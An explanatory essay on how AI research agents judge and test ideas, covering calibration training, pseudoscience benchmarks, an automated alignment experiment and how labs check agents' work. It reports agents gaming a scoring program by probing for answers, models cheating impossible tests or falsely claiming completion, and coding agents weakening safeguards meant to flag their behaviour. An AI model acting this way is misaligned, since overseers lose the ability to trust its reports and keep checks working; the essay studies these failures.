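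The team recruited 24 experts to work under the same rules, with at least two on each problem, and used the best expert's attempt on each as the standard. If that expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on the seven problems it did not refuse, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in pay.

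Choosing which experiments to run is different from forecasting their results. Suppose one experiment has a 90% chance of raising a score by 1 point and another has a 20% chance of raising it by 10. The expected gains are 0.9 and 2 points, so a researcher should usually run the second, even though it will probably fail. An experiment can also be worth running for what the researcher learns from it, which is nothing if the result is already certain. A researcher with 40 hours can also try something else after a bad choice, whereas a forecaster gets only one attempt at each prediction.

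Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because scores vary randomly between runs. The best models' error was about halfway between these figures. It had been falling by about 0.05 a year, while the multiplier for choosing experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but progress in forecasting clearly hasn't accelerated as suddenly.

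The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, which is a fault in judging soundness that a good final score can hide.

The multiplier also depends on having a clear target. When the scoring method was hidden on four problems, the multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The benchmark supplied the problems, so it didn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

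### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities by changing what they reward. Suppose that a model gives an answer and a confidence q, and that the answer's true chance of being right is p. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so on average the model earns:

expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

This formula does not include the stated confidence q. A model gets the same reward for an answer whether it states 51% or 99% confidence, so training gives it no incentive to report its uncertainty accurately. The formula also penalizes a wild guess no more than an answer of "I don't know".

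Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the opening section, which gives:

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The two methods compare as follows for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

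| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Some proper scoring rules would not work here, because a model could score higher with an absurd answer than with its best one. The logarithmic score subtracts a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, a model that gives it with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could earn 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the honest model earns 0.25 on average, and the absurd answer still earns 0.

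Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the usual reward, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. RLCR reduced this gap to 3 points and hardly changed accuracy (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On mathematics problems, the gap fell from 26 to 10 points. On six sets of questions unlike those used in training, it fell from 46 to 21 points, which is still poor calibration.

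None of those questions concerned research ideas. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt so far, and uses 96,000 biological hypotheses with known results. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. The model reads the results of up to 16 related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Exactly half of the hypotheses are true, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

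Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, because the probabilities they stated were generally too low. Among versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B trained with proper scoring rules, the best had a better Brier score, 0.177, and an AUC of 0.82.

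When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. They acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. In a field where 5% of hypotheses are true, a model trained this way could be far too optimistic.

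Mule and colleagues came close to calibration training on research ideas, though that was not their aim. Their simplest method penalised the model by the logarithmic score of the probability it gave to the winning idea. That is safe here because the model only forecasts the winner and doesn't also produce an answer that it could deliberately get wrong to improve its score. But its probabilities concern only which of two ideas wins, and none of these teams trained a model to state the chance that a single open-ended idea will work.

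Igoe and colleagues found that their trained model's better probabilities led to better choices of experiment when a formula used them to calculate which result should reduce uncertainty the most. When asked directly which experiment to look at next, the trained model chose no better than the others. The first experiment chosen with the formula removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss, compared with 0.062 for the best choice by a prompted model.

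### Naming the result that would refute an idea

A biological hypothesis about one gene has a clear answer, but most research proposals are too vague to score. Almost any result could count as a success for a proposal to "improve reasoning". *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lit2Test, a benchmark in which a model reads four related papers and writes a proposal with six parts: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the deciding measurement, the result that would support the hypothesis, and the result that would refute it.

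Some papers disagree about how to reduce invented facts in systems that answer questions from long documents. One attributes the reduction to an extra reasoning step, while another finds that retrieving more passages is enough. A researcher might hypothesize that the extra step helps even when systems with and without it retrieve the same passages, and count the hypothesis as refuted if the step reduces wrong answers by less than two percentage points. An assistant can then state a probability that the hypothesis will survive the test. Once someone runs the experiment, anyone can code the outcome as 0 or 1 and calculate a Brier score without asking the researcher what the idea meant.

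In Lit2Test, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared experiment proposals from four models in 1,200 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. In 250 of the pairs, the result was a tie or the winner changed when the order did. Proposals from GPT-5.2 won most often, followed by those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results rank the models' skill at designing tests, but they aren't evidence about whether the hypotheses are true, because nobody ran the proposed experiments.

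The result that would refute a proposal seldom helped separate good proposals from bad ones. In a closer check of 180 judgements, it favoured one proposal over the other in only 33, because nearly all the proposals had an adequate one. Stating such a result is useful to whoever checks the idea later, but Wang and colleagues also found that requiring it didn't make the ideas better.

A proposal can also leave a gap between the results that would support its idea and those that would refute it. If a gain of two points would support the idea and a gain of zero would refute it, a gain of one point does neither. A forecaster would have to give probabilities for all three outcomes, unless the author set a single threshold in advance. Even a clear refutation may apply only to the small experiment, and a broader version of the idea could still be correct.

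### Where outcomes mislead

Researchers mostly test ideas they already like. If a laboratory runs only the ideas that its assistant rates at 70% or higher, it can check whether those ratings are accurate but not whether the ideas rated 20% deserved to be dropped. The same gap affected Aletheia, because nobody graded its rejected answers. One remedy is to run a random tenth of the rejected ideas and count each success as ten. Most of these experiments will fail, so few laboratories will want to pay for them.

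The pairs that Wen and colleagues collected also came only from ideas that somebody thought worth writing a paper about, so they include few that failed outright. The Stanford study avoided most of this selection by assigning ideas at random and reviewing every finished project. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

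An experiment may also fail because it was run badly. Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result with both. One of the exceptions arose because a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and used a trivial prediction instead. The ideas were small, precise changes to a program, and a 100-hour project leaves more room for error.

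Such failures make a good judge look overconfident. Suppose that 70% of a group of ideas are sound, but a fifth of the sound ones fail because of poor execution. Only 56% will succeed, even if the judge correctly gave each idea a 70% chance of being sound. Training on those outcomes would teach the judge to answer 56%, which is the right probability that an attempt will succeed but too low for the probability that the idea is sound. A researcher deciding whether to try again needs to know how likely the idea is to be sound.

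Results also arrive late. The Stanford group published its ratings in September 2024 and the outcomes in June 2025, and the agent's model is now long out of date. Successive models can judge the same work very differently, as two versions of Claude Opus did when reviewing ICLR 2027 papers, so a good record for one version may not hold for the next. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the delay by choosing problems that a program can usually score in under ten minutes. A clinical trial can take years, and the model that predicted its result will probably have been replaced several times before the result is known.

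## Research agents that act on their own verdicts, including in alignment research

In most of the cases so far, a person read the verdict and decided what to do. Allan Brooks eventually checked ChatGPT's praise with another chatbot, and members of the AAAI-26 committee could disregard an AI review. A research agent working alone acts on its own verdicts. It decides which of its ideas to pursue, whether a result is good enough to count, and what to put in the paper. A mistake at one step carries over to the next, and readers may have no way to notice it, because the agent also chose what to report.

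Unlike a chatbot giving an opinion, an agent can also run an experiment to find out whether it was right. In TasteVal, the best model used its experiments more efficiently than expert researchers did. But an agent usually has many more ideas than it can test, and it has to choose its experiments before it can learn from them.

### Choosing the best of a thousand ideas

Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 ideas, scores them all and pursues the one with the highest score. Its scores have a correlation of 0.35 with the ideas' true quality, which is the highest correlation that Bao and colleagues found between an LLM judge's ratings and scientists' own. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then:

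expected quality = correlation × score

The highest of 1,000 scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so the expected quality of the idea with that score is 0.35 × 3.2, or about 1.1 standard deviations above average. About 130 of the 1,000 ideas are better than that. The top-scoring idea has about a 10% chance of being among the best 1%, and a slightly higher chance of being below average.

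The idea ranked first partly because it is good and partly because the judge's errors happened to raise its score. An agent that takes the score at face value will expect almost three times the quality it gets. Multiplying every score by 0.35 would make the agent's expectations realistic, but the agent would still choose the same idea.

| Ideas scored | Score of the top idea | Its expected quality (correlation 0.35) | Its expected quality (correlation 0.7) |
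|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Generating more ideas raises the quality of the chosen idea only slowly. On average, a judge with a correlation of 0.7 picks as good an idea from ten as the weaker judge picks from 1,000. Testing more than one idea helps much more. If the agent with the weaker judge ran accurate experiments on its ten top-scored ideas and kept the best, the expected quality would rise from 1.1 to about 2.4.

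Real judges may do worse than this at the top of the list. A judge can reach a correlation of 0.35 mostly by recognising bad ideas, while ranking the good ones little better than chance. The models that reviewed ICLR 2026 papers had this weakness. They rated accepted papers above rejected ones but did not separate talks from posters.

### When the judge shares the author's errors

The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to how the ideas were generated. In many research agents, the same model generates the ideas and judges them, so a false belief that led to a bad idea will also make that idea look right to the model.

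Suppose 20 of 100 ideas are sound, and a judge approves 90% of the sound ones. If the judge is unrelated to the author and approves 10% of the unsound ideas, it passes 18 sound ideas and 8 unsound ones, so 69% of its approvals are right. If the judge shares the author's misconceptions and approves 60% of the unsound ideas, it passes 18 sound ideas and 48 unsound ones, so only 27% of its approvals are right.

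A judge built on another company's model is less likely to share the agent's errors, but perhaps only slightly. LLM judges built on different models often agree with one another more than with scientists, and some give AI hypotheses higher novelty scores than scientists' own hypotheses. A proof checker or a laboratory measurement does not depend on the model's judgment, but the agent still has to revise its verdict when the result contradicts it.

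Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study in which AI agents worked on chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution, and could run simulated or real experiments. The researchers annotated every step of 619 attempts. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the attempts and made a claim without any evidence in 53%. When evidence contradicted them, they successfully used it to change their output only 26% of the time.

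The 68% may be less bad than it sounds, because a long task gives an agent many chances to slip. An agent that overlooked one result in ten would miss at least one in 69% of tasks with 11 results. The 26% is harder to excuse, but the study did not include models trained to reason step by step before answering, which most current research agents use.

### Reports in support of absurd claims

*PseudoBench* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities, tests whether agents will write up pseudoscience. It has 200 pseudoscientific claims on subjects from perpetual motion to the soul, each with a few sentences of supposed evidence. The team filtered 8,484 items from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for unorthodox theories, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how absurd each remaining claim was, and drew the 200 from the most absurd. It left out anything that scientists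 still seriously debate.

Seven agents received each claim and had to plan a study, write the code, make the figures and deliver a finished paper. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other six on GPT-5.4, both since superseded. Average times ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes per paper.

GPT-5.4 then graded each paper on 14 criteria in three groups. Quality is how much the paper resembles a proper research paper, alignment is how faithfully it keeps to the claim and the supplied evidence, and persuasiveness is how effectively it makes the claim look scientific. With each group on a scale from 0 to 100, the main score is:

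resistance = 100 − (quality + alignment + persuasiveness) / 3

The best agent, OpenClaw, scored 27.4. Claude Code had the lowest resistance, 15.4, although it refused outright most often, for 4% of the claims.

These resistance scores are hard to interpret because the formula includes quality. An agent that wrote an excellent paper refuting the claim could get 100 for quality and 0 for the other two components, which gives a resistance of 67. It could reach 100 only by writing a bad paper. The alignment scores are more informative. They range from 67 to 85, which shows that the agents mostly supported the claims.

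The prompt also told the agents to do this. It asked for methods "more favorable to supporting the proposition" and told agents not to check the claim against outside sources. An agent could therefore recognise that a claim was false and support it anyway, much as models in BrokenMath tried to prove whatever the user asked them to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 easily identified these claims as absurd when the team asked it directly.

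To see how much the orders mattered, the team ran Codex, OpenAI's agent, on all 200 claims again without them.

| Codex's papers | Original prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Alignment | 77.6 | 42.5 |
| Persuasiveness | 74.2 | 19.7 |
| Resistance | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Rejected or replaced the claim | 7.0% | 48.5% |

The neutral prompt removed most of the persuasiveness and more than doubled the resistance, so the headline scores largely measure obedience to the prompt. *PseudoBench* still counts the other 51.5% of the papers as supporting pseudoscience. That is probably too many, because a paper counted as a rejection only if it got the lowest grade for preserving the claim, and one that weakened the claim considerably could get the next grade up. The neutral prompt may still have asked for material in favour of the claim, since the listed changes affect only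 the closing rules. A fairer test would ask the agent to find out whether the claim is true.

Most of the papers GPT-5.4 graded came from GPT-5.4 itself, so it might have overlooked its own faults. The team checked this on 100 of Codex's papers. A human annotator gave them an average hazard score (100 minus resistance) of 79.3, GPT-5.4 gave 76.3, and judges from Anthropic and Google gave 81.5 and 85.7. GPT-5.4 was slightly more lenient than the annotator, but it matched the annotator's individual grades more closely than the other two judges did. The shared errors described above matter less here because the judge was given a claim known to be pseudoscience and only had to decide whether the paper supported it.

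Agents resisted claims in physics, engineering and earth science less than claims in mathematics or about consciousness and mystic energy. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how much of the original content survived, the first group scored 86 to 87 and the second 74 to 75. The team suggests that an agent can refute a mathematical claim by calculation and that mystical claims don't sound like science, while a false claim in physics comes with formulas and models that an agent can elaborate without meeting a contradiction. That explanation fits the scores, though nobody has tested it separately. It also fits the Brooks case, in which the theory became more convincing as ChatGPT added code and technical terms.

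All 200 claims are false, so the benchmark can't show how agents would treat true claims that sound just as odd, such as the fact that clocks run faster on mountains.

### Nine agents on an alignment problem

Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is one of the fields AI companies most want to automate. In 2025, agents were taking over parts of the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates situations for testing a model's behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic researchers gave agents a whole problem to work on, from proposing methods to testing them, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the results.

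The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model should end up better than its teacher, ideally as good as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the share of that gap the method recovers:

gap recovered = (new method − weak teacher) / (training on correct answers − weak teacher)

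Each term on the right is an accuracy. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct answers would bring the student to 80%, a method that brings it to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The teacher and student were small open-weight models that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97 of it. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

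The comparison was unequal because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had several times as many working hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring program that returned the gap recovered on the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into practice material. If the scores of identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 runs will score about five points above the average. Some agents selected runs this way, trying many random starting points and using the luckiest model to train the next.

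Other agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In a coding version of the task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. In a math version, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

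The agents' methods also had mixed success on other tasks and on a larger model. The researchers tried two ideas from the chat task on mathematics and code, adjusting only the settings. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's first guesses were too poor for the method to build on. The researchers then adapted a third idea, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. They suspect they got too little information out of the larger model and that a better version might still work.

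An agent that reported "this method recovers 0.97 of the gap" would have been right about the test but badly overconfident about the production model. The usual safeguard, a test on harder questions of the same type, did not expose all the shortcuts, because some in the mathematics and code tasks worked on the harder questions too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

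The experiment also supports the earlier arithmetic about choosing ideas. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents made much less progress when they used it. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and the pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Agents left to choose for themselves soon converged on the same few directions. Giving each agent a different, loosely described direction produced faster progress and a higher final score. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good taste or only variety. That doubt is reasonable when an experiment takes under two hours, but less so when a project allows only one attempt.

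### Whether people can evaluate alignment research

The agents in that experiment had a metric to improve. Much of the disagreement about automating alignment research is over how often such a metric exists. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thinks that success is possible but that there are many ways to fail, and that a central one is the difficulty of evaluating the results. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, he calls safe automation basically the key question for solving alignment. He expects experimental work to be easier to automate than conceptual work because experiments give clearer feedback.

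Even basic concepts such as "scheming" are unsettled. Bowkis and colleagues define it as secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, while an earlier definition by Carlsmith covers only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Two teams could therefore agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it was scheming.

A LessWrong forum comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that progress in AI capability eventually appears in objective measures, such as revenue or the output of chip factories, whereas people have to judge alignment and may judge it wrongly. It adds that developers can recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but may not recover from a failure of alignment.

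Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute develop this into a detailed argument about honest mistakes, setting aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests or signals inside the network, and have to judge what these imply about a system in the real world. The result is a probability that the next model is safe. Nobody can check its calibration in the usual way, because each model supplies only one outcome, which may come too late to be useful.

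People face the same difficulty when they do the research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. This is the selection problem again, with the reviewer as the judge.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.
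- Agents produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.
- Agents with the same training tend to make the same errors, so many studies can be wrong together.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that ten studies each have a 50% chance of detecting it if it is. All ten find nothing. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would escape all of them only once in 1,024 times, so the probability of scheming falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and could never have detected anything. The probability of scheming then falls only to about 2%, which is 200 times as high. This can happen even if every study's calculations are correct, and an eleventh study with the same assumption would add almost no evidence.

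A harmless example occurred in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. One mistake had therefore invalidated three results that could have been counted as separate successes. Mathematicians could find that error quickly, but when several results share a wrong assumption about how models behave, there may be no specific line that a reader can check.

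The main reply is that much alignment research is more ordinary than this. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that many of its tasks are common in software and machine learning, such as debugging large programs and obtaining good training data, and agents are already useful for these. Wen and colleagues go further and conclude that automated research is already practical wherever an outcome can be scored. In their view, the difficulty of designing good tests now limits progress. Carlsmith also hopes that automating experimental work will make the conceptual problems easier to solve.

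The weak-to-strong experiment offers some support for both sides, because agents made rapid progress on a scored problem but people had to discover that some of the scores were meaningless. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even well-defined tasks involve judgement calls, such as which bad behaviours to test for, and that agents will eventually design the tests too. An agent that writes a flawed test and then improves its score on it is again judging its own ideas.

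The two sides differ most over whether skill at problems that people can score carries over to problems they can't. Nobody can measure that directly, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest some indirect tests. Researchers could give agents finished projects whose results appeared after the agents' training, so that the researchers already know the right conclusion. They could give non-specialists questions that only specialists can settle, and see which methods help them reach the specialists' answer. Or one team could have an agent hide a known number of errors in a collection of papers, then count how many a second team misses when it searches for them with agents' help.

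### How laboratories check their agents' work

So far, the companies' main safeguard is that people still make the most important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still judged which ideas and results to pursue, and little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

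OpenAI used another AI agent to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring progress on programming, where it is usually clear whether the code works, but it may exclude many research conclusions. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeed, the reported success rate is 50%. If 10 of the other 40 also succeeded, the true rate is 40%.

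OpenAI published a second report in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, all for tasks completed without human help.

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August–October) |
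| Writing code that runs models for users | | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase may not be due only to better models. The figures also measure how often agents finish a task, not how well they judge an idea. The evidence on judgement comes from interviews. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

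Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the estimate, so this is another case of a model judging its own family's work. In November, METR, an independent evaluation group, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion.

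System cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, contain some evidence about whether agents report their results honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite two from spring 2026. Given programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both. Impossible tasks are a severe test, but research resembles them more than most work does, because many good-sounding ideas cannot succeed and the agent should then report that they failed.

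Agents can also affect the checks on their own work. EconoTimes, citing an incident report from October, reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A checking system that agents can edit needs a person, or at least a separate system, to confirm that it still works.

An honest agent can still reach wrong conclusions, and its success rate on tasks does not show how often it does. A laboratory could find out by having its agents state a probability with every research conclusion, then having people repeat the work behind a random sample of those conclusions without seeing the agents' answers. The sample would have to include some ideas the agents abandoned.
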